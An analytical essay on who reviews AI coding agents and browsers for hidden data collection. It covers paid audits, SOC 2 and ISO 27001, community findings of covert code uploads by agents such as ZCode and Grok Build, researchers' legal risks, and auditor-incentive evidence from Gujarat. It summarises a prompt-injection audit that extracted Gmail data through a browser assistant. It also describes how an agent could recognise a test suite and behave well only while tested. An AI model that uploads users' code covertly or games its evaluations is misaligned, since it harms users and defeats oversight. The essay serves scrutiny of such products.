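No firm seems to have published a commissioned review of a coding agent. The closest example is Trail of Bits' review of Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can read pages and act in the user's accounts. Perplexity, the AI company that makes Comet, hired Trail of Bits before the browser's launch. The firm published *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* in February 2026, about seven months after the launch.

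The testers first drew up a threat model, which sets out what needs protecting, who might attack it and how. They then tried to hijack the assistant with hidden instructions, a method called prompt injection. They found four techniques that could each extract private information from a user's Gmail account. Trail of Bits turned the findings into five recommendations for anyone building similar products, and Perplexity published its own account of how it responded.

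This review is good work. The firm published specific findings even though they were embarrassing to its client. But Perplexity had hired the firm to test security, so the findings concern how an outsider could trick the assistant, not what Perplexity itself did with the email its assistant read. The same testers could probably have answered much of that second question with the same equipment.

Anyone who wants to rely on a review like this should ask for the full report as well as the article, to find out how many people did the testing and for how long, which version they tested, whether they saw the source code, and what the client excluded from the review. Four successful attacks are more reassuring after three months of testing than after three days, when many more probably remain.

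### SOC 2 reports

Vendors more often show customers a SOC 2 report, in which accountants give an opinion on a company's controls over customer data. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that certified public accountants carry out these examinations under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The process runs roughly like this:

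1. The company decides which of five subjects to cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory.
2. Its managers describe the system and list their controls. One control might be that a manager must approve each new account with access to customer files.
3. The accountants judge whether the controls are suitable. A Type 1 report stops there and applies to a single date.
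4. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. They might pick 25 new accounts and look for the approvals.
5. They write an opinion and list any control that failed a test.

These criteria don't require an accountant to run the agent and watch its traffic. The privacy criteria cover collection, but only of personal information, and they measure it against the company's own stated objectives. Source code would normally fall under the confidentiality criteria, which cover how a company protects and disposes of information it already holds. An accountant could therefore find that a vendor protected uploaded repositories well and deleted them on time, without considering whether the vendor should have had them.

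A Type 2 report is more useful for checking who could read stored code and whether the vendor deleted it, since outsiders can hardly test either. It helps only if the examination covered the storage that holds the code. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to check whether the systems they depend on are in scope or "carved out", when the testing took place and what has changed since. For a coding agent, the customer should also check that the system description names the upload servers.

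Vendors often describe SOC 2 reports loosely on their websites. A SOC 2 report is not a certification, according to a Journal of Accountancy podcast, and accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations. A vendor that calls itself "SOC 2 compliant" has told its customers only that a report exists. The report may list failed controls, and customers usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to read it.

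### ISO 27001 certification

A company can be certified to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The company assesses its own risks, chooses controls to deal with them and justifies leaving out any of the 93 controls in the standard's annex. An outside auditor first reads the company's documents, then visits to check that staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

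For this kind of review, the weakness is in the first step. A company that collects repositories will list thieves and careless employees as risks to them, but it is unlikely to list itself. The certificate also covers only the part of the company named in its scope statement, which can leave out the team that builds the agent.

### When the paperwork is wrong

Accountants have become worried about the quality of SOC 2 work. According to Journal of Accountancy, companies that sell software for preparing the reports now promise them in weeks or even hours, and some have built networks of small accounting firms that sign large numbers of them. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman complained that any five reports from such a firm can be identical apart from the client's logo. According to the same article, a rushed examiner may also take the client's word on matters that need testing. A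 review of the vendor's own conduct has to test what the vendor says.

The most serious allegations concern Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software. In March 2026 an anonymous former customer accused the company of writing auditors' conclusions before any independent review and of giving customers minutes of board meetings that never happened (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). DeepDelver also alleged that audit firms then signed whatever they received, and published a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports to support these claims.

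Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says it does not issue reports at all. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve explains that the reports look alike because they follow standard templates. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, called the posts a smear campaign built on stolen data. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator has since removed Delve from its directory.

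None of this proves fraud, and DeepDelver is an unhappy customer whom nobody can question. But Kaushik confirmed that the spreadsheet was genuine by calling it stolen. He also wrote that Delve had fallen short of its standards, was removing audit firms that did not meet them, and had halted any automation that interacted with audit workflows. So even on Delve's account, some customers probably hold reports from auditors whom Delve no longer recommends.

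LiteLLM, one company caught up in the dispute, makes a developer tool that gives programs a single connection to more than 100 AI models. Its website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of its Python package, which collected passwords and cloud keys from the machines that installed them. The attackers had got in through a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM used in its release process. TechInformed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification.

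The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and an honest examiner who sampled controls a few months earlier could easily have missed the weakness, so it would be wrong to blame the breach on a bad audit. The case better shows how little a customer can learn from either credential about the program they install on a given day. LiteLLM then looked for new auditors and announced the result in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

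### What a review costs

Firms rarely publish prices, since most quote for each job. DeepDelver reports that Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000, then lowered the price to $13,000 during the call. After the customer mentioned a competitor, the price fell to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the entire $6,000 went to the penetration test, it would cover only $30 an hour, far too little to pay skilled testers in the United States. DeepDelver adds that the customer later claimed a penetration test on its public security page, though it had received only a vulnerability scan.

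British public buyers have better information, because suppliers in the government's G-Cloud catalogue have to publish their prices, often as day rates, which buyers can use to check a quote. At £1,000 a day, for example, the 25 person-days in ANSSI's standard evaluation would cost £25,000. A quote of £5,000 would cover only five days at that rate, so a firm offering it is not planning the same work.

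### Would another reviewer have found the same things?

A commercial security firm will probably not find every flaw in a coding agent. In a 2013 experiment, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. The reviewers were freelancers, so established firms may vary less, but a clean report from a single reviewer is weak evidence that a program has no flaws.

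Hiring more reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. If each has a probability *p* of noticing a given flaw, independently of the others, then the probability that *n* reviewers all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.4, one reviewer misses the flaw 60% of the time and three all miss it about 22% of the time. But the independence assumption fails badly for a background upload, because three firms told to look for outside attackers can all see the upload and leave it out of their reports. Adding one firm with a different brief would help more than adding two with the same brief.

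Accountants at least check each other's work. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) states that enrolled firms must undergo a peer review every three years. But the AICPA has found that these reviews can also miss problems, and in May 2026 it warned that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Where the risk looks high, peer reviewers may need to compare about five files from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work probably does not meet professional standards. The AICPA also has experts recheck some of the peer reviewers' conclusions.

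A large company that receives SOC 2 reports from dozens of suppliers can use the same method by comparing the reports from each accounting firm to see whether they differ in anything but the names.

### Scoring vendors by their documents

Customers who cannot afford a review may turn to published rankings. AL-Maamari (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Copilot?*, compared five AI coding assistants on 14 criteria, scoring each as not met, partially met or fully met. Two experts, a legal specialist and a data protection officer, assessed the criteria and divided 100 points among three categories according to the risk to privacy:

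- Technical safeguards, such as encryption and filtering out secrets, received 42.5%.
- Data governance and legal compliance received 32.5%.
- Transparency and user control received 25%.

Google Gemini came first with 89.25 out of 100, followed by Anthropic's Claude with 81.88, GitHub Copilot with 78.75, Amazon Q Developer with 72.38 and OpenAI's GPT models with 68. The most useful finding is probably that four of the five left it to users to keep passwords and other secrets out of their prompts.

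The decimals suggest more precision than the method can give. The gap between Gemini and Claude equals a drop from "fully met" to "partially met" on one technical criterion and one transparency criterion, so a slightly stricter reading of two policies could erase it. The weights also produce strange results. Training on users' code by default can lower a product's score by at most 6.5 points, and Gemini came first even though its consumer version did so.

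The larger problem is that AL-Maamari scored documents and tested no software, so a vendor with excellent policies would score very well even if its agent secretly uploaded data. Most of the evidence came from the vendors, though it included some outside material such as fines, court orders and SOC 2 reports. OpenAI, for example, lost credit because a court had ordered it to keep data that it had promised to delete.

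The documents also went out of date quickly. They date from mid-2025, when Claude was the only one of the five that did not train on consumers' data unless they opted in. That August, Anthropic announced that it would ask consumers to choose whether to allow training, with the switch set to allow it by default. The scorecard is still a reasonable checklist for reading a vendor's policies, if the reader looks up the current ones.

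### Research that nobody commissioned

Security firms also examine products without a client, and they have revealed more about what these products do with data this way than in their published paid reviews. Akamai, an American company that sells web and security services, published an analysis of CodeAudit AI in October 2026. Zargarov, who wrote it, did not need the developer's consent because anyone who installs a VS Code extension can unpack it and read the code.

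The extension uploaded any paste of more than about 50 characters, along with the file's name and location, the time and a user identifier. Its ordinary review commands checked for consent first, but the paste uploads did not. The extension also kept a log on the user's disk of everything typed, pasted or deleted, so a password typed by mistake and immediately deleted would still be in the log.

Zargarov could not see what the server did with the code. The upload was for "similarity analysis", and she acknowledges that some of the collection may have supported real features. The extension had no published description of its data collection, and its linked source repository was unavailable, so she judged it by what users would reasonably expect. That standard seems fair for an extension that advertises reviews on request.

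Akamai had an obvious commercial motive. It ends the article by recommending its own product, Akamai API Security, which it says "ensures" that such traffic is flagged and blocked. Akamai doesn't test that claim in the analysis. The findings about the extension don't depend on it, though, because Akamai names the extension and others can examine the same code.

Publicity influences what firms examine and publish. A firm gets attention for reporting an alarming flaw in a popular product, but almost none for reporting that an extension behaves properly. Allan (2025), in *Snyk Security Labs Testing Update*, explains that the security company Snyk picks new and popular developer tools for its research, which is why it tested Cursor. Firms may never examine less popular agents, so a lack of bad news about those agents is weak evidence that they are safe.

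Uninvited researchers also set their own rules. In the same month, a Snyk researcher drew criticism for publishing packages named after parts of Cursor that sent data from any computer that installed them. A paying client could have prohibited this method beforehand.

Even so, unpaid research is a good source of ideas for a paid review. Zargarov recommends, for example, checking that consent applies to every route by which code can leave the machine, including background tasks. A commissioner could copy that into the brief almost word for word.

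## Community reviewers who work without a contract

The people who exposed Grok Build's uploads, Claude Code's hidden markers and ZCode's snapshots worked without a client or contract. Some were ordinary users, like ferstar, while others, like cereblab, investigate products independently. Maintainers of open-source projects also join in, since they have the skills and often use coding agents themselves. Feng Ruohang, who repeated ferstar's investigation, maintains Pigsty, a free package for running the PostgreSQL database.

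Many community reviewers investigate because their own code is at risk, and some enjoy the puzzle or want the recognition. Wes Eklund, an Amazon cloud engineer and self-described "huge fan" of Elon Musk's work, tracked Grok Build's uploads until a remote setting stopped them. Eklund then told Musk publicly, according to Gergely, that the collection went well beyond debugging data. Rivals help spread such findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted about the uploads, and Musk promised a few hours later to publish the code.

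None of these motives ensures that someone will review a particular product by a particular date. Z.ai had announced more than a million ZCode users by August, according to 红星资本局's *智谱ZCode“偷传用户代码”风波持续发酵，一企业发函要求作出12项答复* (2026), but the uploads became public only because one user wondered where his disk space had gone. If ZCode had deleted the files left over from its failed uploads, ferstar might never have noticed. A customer who has to choose an agent by March can't count on a chance discovery like this before then.

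Cases found by amateurs also don't show that formal reviews miss these problems, because the public may never hear about a problem that was fixed before release. Suppose 20 vendors plan an undisclosed upload, hired reviewers stop 15 of them before release, and outsiders later discover the other five. The public would hear only of the five that outsiders found. The vendors in the 2026 cases don't seem to have published any earlier outside review of their data behaviour, so these cases provide little evidence of how well such a review would have worked.

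### What makes an unpaid finding credible

A pseudonymous stranger has no professional reputation to offer, so the evidence has to convince readers who don't trust the author. cereblab's study is a good model. Five steps matter most:

1. Publish hashes and captures, so that readers can check the claims. cereblab gives a separate search command for each count in the main log: 83 successful storage requests, of which 82 carried content, of which 73 were chunks of about 75 MB. Remove login tokens before publishing.
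2. State what the evidence does not show, near the top.
3. Give others what they need to repeat the test, including the prompts and settings.
4. Correct errors in the original post, where people who read the first version will see them.
5. Protect other people's data. Use your own account and machine, a throwaway repository and fake passwords.

A hash proves only that a file has not changed since its author published the hash. Someone could invent a log and hash it, so replication by a stranger is much stronger evidence than an appendix of hashed logs.

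The second step matters because news reports tend to leave out the caveats. The Tom's Hardware headline *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes* is misleading. According to the article, ferstar's large archive failed to upload, and only a 15 KB file went through.

Researchers must also decide when to tell the vendor. If criminals could exploit a flaw, researchers should usually give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. But if the vendor deliberately built the agent to upload users' code, an early warning lets it stop the upload by changing a remote setting before anyone else can confirm the finding. A sensible compromise is to have a second person capture the upload, then warn the vendor and publish soon afterwards, since users' code is leaving their machines in the meantime.

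### Chengming Technology's accusation

Chengming Technology, a small software company in Taiyuan, China, accused Z.ai in an open letter on the evening of 19 September 2026. (The Indian Express dates the accusation to the 18th, but the letter responds to the apology Z.ai made that evening.) Chengming said its "independent" forensic work had found automatic bulk uploads of complete source code, database passwords, cloud credentials and employees' personal information. It also said it had detected an upload in the early hours of the 18th, after ZCode's supposed fix.

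A company representative named Wang gave 红星资本局 figures of six workspaces, 34,549 files and about 425 MB. Z.ai's staff called the story untrue. On 21 September Chengming withdrew its statement, saying it had "wrong evidence", and did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Chengming doesn't seem to have published any captures, hashes or method, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong. Wang said the company had discovered the uploads by checking its disks. It may have found ZCode's local lists of packed files and taken them as proof of delivery. ferstar's stuck archive shows how easily that could happen. Chengming may also have withdrawn the accusation for some other reason, since Wang had said that Z.ai had been in touch and that talks were being arranged. No public evidence supports that, and it is natural to accept the stated reason, but published captures would have let others check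 the accusation whatever Chengming later said.

The withdrawal doesn't weaken ferstar's or Feng's findings, which rest on separate evidence. Chengming's questions also remain reasonable. According to DoNews, Chengming had asked Z.ai to explain by 10 October who held the private key, to hand over complete logs of access, downloads and exports, and to define exactly what it meant by "destroyed". Any customer could ask the same without claiming to have forensic proof.

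### Legal exposure

A researcher's legal risk depends mainly on whether they touch the vendor's servers, take the program apart or publish its code.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Recording traffic on your own laptop would not normally break this law, but probing a vendor's servers might. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but a vendor can still sue. Copyright law also prohibits bypassing technical locks on software. An exemption for good-faith security research runs until October 2027, but it covers looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a vendor could argue that a deliberate upload by its software is neither.

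Contract terms are a more common obstacle. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms in 2025 prohibited reverse engineering except where the law overrides the ban. American courts have enforced similar clauses, even though taking a program apart to study it can be fair use under copyright law. A federal appeals court did so in *Bowers v. Baystate* in 2003. Publishing recovered code adds to the risk. In 2025 Anthropic sent a copyright takedown notice after a developer posted a reconstruction of Claude Code's source on GitHub.

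European law gives clearer protection to someone who watches a program run. Under the EU's Software Directive of 2009, a lawful user may observe, study and test a program while using it, and a contract can't take that right away. The directive is stricter about decompiling (turning a finished program back into readable code), which it permits mainly to make other software work with the program. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors, but an upload that works as intended probably doesn't count as an error. A wire capture is therefore legally safer in Europe than decompiling.

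Accessing the vendor's servers is riskier. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found in Modern Solution's software to open the company's database, where he discovered that customers' data was exposed. ZCode's client received temporary credentials for Alibaba's storage. A researcher who used such credentials to explore that storage could face a similar charge, and might see other people's code. Belgium is more lenient and has, since 2023, protected researchers who report flaws to its national cybersecurity centre and meet certain conditions.

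Chinese copyright law allows people to bypass technical locks for security testing and reverse-engineering research. The Supreme People's Court has also said that taking apart a lawfully obtained product does not infringe trade secrets. But rules in force since September 2021 restrict publication. Researchers may not publish a vulnerability before the vendor has a fix unless they first consult the vendor and report to two ministries. They may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the vendor.

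It is unclear whether these rules cover a vendor's own uploads. The Indian Express describes the ZCode problem as a "software vulnerability" that Z.ai had patched. If it was one, ferstar might have needed to wait before publishing. But Z.ai thanked the developers who found the problem and promised to reward future reports, according to DoNews.

### What safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. It binds only the company that makes it, so prosecutors, other customers and the cloud provider that hosts the vendor's files can still act against those researchers.

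Disclosure rules can also restrict when reviewers publish their findings. In 2025, OpenAI's disclosure policy treated research that followed it as authorised, but researchers had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI agreed to their release. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but for a finding about OpenAI's own conduct, it would let the company under review decide when the public hears about it.

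*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a broader system. Researchers would submit standard reports on AI flaws, AI companies would run disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a coordinating centre would pass reports to every company affected. The paper's definition of "flaw" includes more than security vulnerabilities, so a privacy setting that failed to stop an upload could count. A safe harbour limited to security vulnerabilities might not cover that.

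Companies have taken up these ideas slowly. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research into AI trustworthiness from the ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because the obstacles came from companies' terms and account rules instead. In January 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne published a model safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue, and to relax conflicting terms of service. None of the major coding agent vendors seems to have announced adopting it. A researcher should therefore read the vendor's policy and, if it doesn't cover data behaviour, ask for written permission, though asking also alerts the vendor.

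### Does anyone read open code?

Gergely argues that a secret upload in Codex would be visible because its client is open source. Open code helps only if someone reads the relevant part. Nobody can count the readers directly, but researchers have measured how much review open-source code receives.

In a 2022 study, Nasif Imtiaz and Laurie Williams examined recent updates to the most downloaded packages in four public registries. A second developer had reviewed all the code in every update for only about 9% of the packages. About a fifth of the updates contained at least one file that someone reading the public repository would not have found there. Many of these files had innocent explanations, such as a build tool generating them.

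Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects survive for more than four years on average. In a 2009 study of the Linux kernel, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. A long list of contributors is therefore poor evidence of careful review, though the finding doesn't show that attention is harmful, since busy files are often the complicated ones.

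The best-known recent case is the backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years and gained permission to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on some servers. Jia Tan disguised the harmful code as test data and included the script that activated it in the release files but not in the public repository.

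Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on PostgreSQL, found the backdoor because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second too long. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had reached most stable systems. Open code helped him explain the delay, but he noticed it by measuring a running program, and nobody had spotted the backdoor by reading the code.

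An upload should be easier to find than that backdoor, since a reader can search for every place where the client opens a connection. Famous agents also attract readers. Willison searched Grok Build's code soon after its release, and Elliot Arledge repaired its tests. Reviewers are much less certain to read next spring's updates. Vendors can make updates easier to review by publishing each change separately, because a 50-line change takes minutes to read. Stan reported that ZCode's release left out its past changes.

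### Cheaper reading with AI

AI tools have removed much of the labour of reading code. A person would need most of a year to read Grok Build's code, which comes to about 8.4 million tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) at roughly ten per line. At $5 per million input tokens, a model could read all of it once for about $42, excluding the cost of its answers and any repeat passes.

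The models also find real flaws. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Newer models are considerably stronger.

Reverse engineering has also become easier. Many coding agents come as compressed JavaScript in which a build tool has replaced meaningful names with single letters. An AI model can suggest sensible names, explain each function and trace where a file's contents go. A developer without specialist training can now attempt work that once needed an expert, so there will probably be more findings like Thereallo's.

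AI assistance will also lead to more mistaken reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the networking tool curl, ended its bounty programme in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports had worn down its volunteers. A model can produce a convincing account of an upload function that never runs. Researchers should ask it what condition triggers the upload and what address receives it, then test the answer by capturing the agent's network traffic. It's also worth running a second model from a different company, especially if the company that made the first model also built the agent.

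### Ways to organise volunteers

Even with cheap tools, somebody still has to look at each agent regularly. One option is a standing panel of volunteers who agree in advance which products to examine. Volunteers with day jobs are probably better at choosing questions and judging evidence than at meeting a testing schedule. The Open Crypto Audit Project, founded in 2013, raised more than $70,000 online to examine TrueCrypt, a free disk encryption program, and then paid professionals to do most of the work. The audit ended in 2015 without finding a deliberate backdoor, but TrueCrypt's developers had abandoned the program a year earlier.

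Fellowships pay for people's time instead. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, has started paying open-source maintainers through a fellowship. A full-time fellow who covered six coding agents could spend about eight weeks a year on each, which is enough to reverse-engineer the agent in depth but not to do so for every release. The work may also stop when the grant ends.

A shared public test suite could automatically install each new release, run the canary test under every privacy setting and publish the results. Testing six agents, each with three releases a week and four settings, would take 72 runs a week, which a few computers could handle. cereblab's published commands and wetlink's script already provide some of the parts. The Debian project similarly rebuilds its packages automatically and publishes which ones match their source code.

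A vendor could program its agent to recognise the suite and behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars in emissions tests until regulators exposed the trick in 2015. The maintainers can make this harder by randomising the file names and tasks, changing accounts and having volunteers run the suite on their own machines. The suite would still miss uploads that occur only under rare conditions, and it could not show what the vendor stores.

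The test suite is the best place to start, because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming curious about a particular product. A fellow could maintain it and investigate odd results. A small panel would be most useful for disputed claims like Chengming's, because the accuser could show its evidence to a few trusted people without publishing its own source code.

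## Who selects and pays the reviewer

Volunteer reviewers choose what to review, but any other reviewer needs a commissioner, who selects the reviewer and sets the terms. For coding agents, the commissioner has usually been the vendor. When the vendor's conduct is in question, the reviewer is working for the company that an unfavorable report would harm most.

### How a vendor can influence a review

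A vendor that commissions its own review can affect the result in at least six ways:

- It can choose a lenient reviewer. Past reports are a fair guide to how harsh a firm's next one will be.
- It can limit the scope to attacks by outsiders.
- It can control access, for example by opening one storage account and not mentioning another.
- It can edit the draft, so that "uploaded private repositories" becomes "could offer clearer indexing options".
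- It can withhold the report, or publish a summary without the worst parts.
- It can offer later work. A reviewer who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be kind, even if nobody mentions it.

Suppose an agent has a real fault, and three reviewers would report it with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the vendor picks the most lenient reviewer, there is a 50% chance that the fault is reported. Choosing the reviewer at random raises that chance to (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3, or about 73%.

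A vendor can gain even more by withholding reports than by picking the lenient reviewer. If it hires all three reviewers separately and publishes only a clean report, the probability that it gets at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.64, even if all three are honest. This assumes that their misses are independent. Choosing a reviewer at random doesn't fix a narrow scope either, because if the contract excludes background uploads, each reviewer's chance of finding the problem falls to roughly zero.

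A developer can influence a reviewer by controlling access as well as by paying. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessors of AI models need the developer's goodwill to get access to its next model, so they may avoid findings that would put that access at risk. This pressure would apply even to an assessor funded entirely by charitable grants.

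### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should hire an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, since factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that could cost around 40,000 to do properly.

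Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the others carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

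1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

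Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%.

Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution when someone else had assigned and paid them. The old results were therefore not simply the work of a few bad firms. Cheating continued under the new rules, though. Auditors still reported 39% of their smoke readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

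The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator punished those plants hardest. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the fall is a bit uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to it. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11.

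The experiment can't separate the effects of the four parts, because the researchers introduced them as a package. But reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a plant could easily bribe an auditor who earns a fixed fee if nobody repeated the readings.

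Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors at random and the plants pay a fixed fee. So the audited companies still pay, but they no longer choose their auditors.

### What carries over to software

Repeat checks carry over best. A second reviewer can take a client with the same hash, run the same canary test and compare the results, which costs less than taking a second pollution reading from a chimney. But the checks only deter a reviewer who would lose enough by being caught. Suppose a reviewer could earn an extra £10,000 by hiding a fault, and someone repeats one test in five. Even if a repeat test always exposes the lie, hiding the fault is profitable on average unless the reviewer would lose more than £50,000 when caught. Losing all future work from a large pool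 of vendors might cost that much, but losing one client probably wouldn't.

The fixed fee makes sense here too, because if reviewers bid against each other for a job that nobody checks, the winner may be the one who plans to do the least work.

Random assignment is harder to copy for coding agents. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. There are only a few major coding agent vendors and perhaps a few dozen firms with the skills to review them, many of which already work for one of the vendors. Choosing randomly among the remaining firms would still be worthwhile, but the vendor could often guess which firm would be chosen.

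In Gujarat, a regulator also enforced the audit requirement. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure, and about 10% of the plants in the study had lost their electricity or water at least once in the previous year. A coding agent vendor can usually decline a review. The Gujarat auditors also had a legal limit for each pollutant, whereas no law sets a numerical limit on how much data an agent may upload.

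Some evidence on servers can't be checked twice. A chimney's emissions can be measured again ten days later, but if a vendor has deleted a storage bucket, a second reviewer can only confirm that it is gone. Repeat checks of storage therefore have to rely on logs that the first reviewer copied.

### Mixed results from accounting and credit ratings

Italy made a similar change between 2012 and 2015, when it began choosing municipal auditors by random draw instead of letting mayors pick the auditors of their own municipalities. In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) found that the share of auditors who served a second term in the same municipality fell from 57% to 1%. Municipalities' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected more property tax. These figures don't directly measure the accuracy of the audits, but they are hard to explain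 if the old auditors were equally demanding.

Vannutelli also found that the effects grew with the auditor's expertise. But in small municipalities, most of the improvement came from auditors who were new to this kind of work. They had as much general accounting experience as the old auditors but no history with the mayors. Someone commissioning a review of a coding agent should probably likewise look for a reviewer who knows the subject but has no history with the vendor.

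South Korea's results are less encouraging. Its regulators used to appoint auditors for selected companies from time to time, and Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found no evidence that those audits were better. They compared the same companies in years with and without an appointed auditor, using measures such as audit hours and how often auditors qualified their opinions. These measures are only proxies for quality, and no one independently rechecked the companies' accounts, the way engineering colleges rechecked the auditors' work in Gujarat.

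In 2019 Korea introduced a cycle in which a company chooses its auditor for six years and the regulator appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim's *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* links the cycle to better financial reporting. But The Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that most of the improvement came in the year before the appointed auditor took over. Companies and their existing auditors probably cleaned up the accounts because they knew a new auditor would soon review them. If so, much of the benefit comes from expecting an outside check, which fits the experience with repeat readings in Gujarat.

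The Korean reforms were also expensive. Average audit fees for listed companies rose 82% between 2017 and 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sharp Increase in Audit Fees After Enforcement of the External Audit Act*. New rules on minimum audit hours account for part of the increase.

Credit rating agencies once sold their opinions to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Standard & Poor's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. In what looks like ordinary bias, Standard & Poor's became more generous after it started charging issuers in 1974, but only for bonds where it had more to gain, such as those likely to bring in high fees.

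Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. Bonsall argues that contracts with issuers improved the flow of private information, so some ratings were more generous because they were better informed.

Both effects probably exist in software reviews. A vendor's cooperation adds fairly little to a review of the client software, because outsiders can already capture the traffic, so there is little reason to accept the bias. Reviewing stored data is nearly impossible without the vendor's cooperation, but outsiders are also least able to notice a biased conclusion there.

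### Routes for commissioning a review

A vendor is not the only possible commissioner. The table gives one real example of each main route, mostly from other industries.

| Route | Who chooses the reviewer? | Who pays? | Who owns the report? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor, unless the contract gives the reviewer a right to publish | Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test its Comet browser |
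| Customer group | The group | Its members | The members, usually in confidence | The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which audits cloud providers for European financial firms |
| Insurer | The insurers or a body they fund | The insurers | That body | The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars in the United States |
| Independent fund | The fund | Donors | The fund and the project, which normally publish it | The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund's review of VeraCrypt |
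| Regulator | The regulator, or the company with its approval | Often the company under review | The regulator, usually in confidence | "Skilled person" reviews for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority |

Customers have organized audits of companies much larger than most coding agent vendors. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group in 2017. Auditors from banks, insurers and exchanges jointly inspect providers such as Microsoft and Google, so each provider goes through one large audit instead of dozens of small ones. The providers agree because financial firms have to secure audit rights in contracts for important outsourced services. Business customers of a coding agent could use their audit rights under Article 28 of the GDPR in a similar way, but individual developers have no such group.

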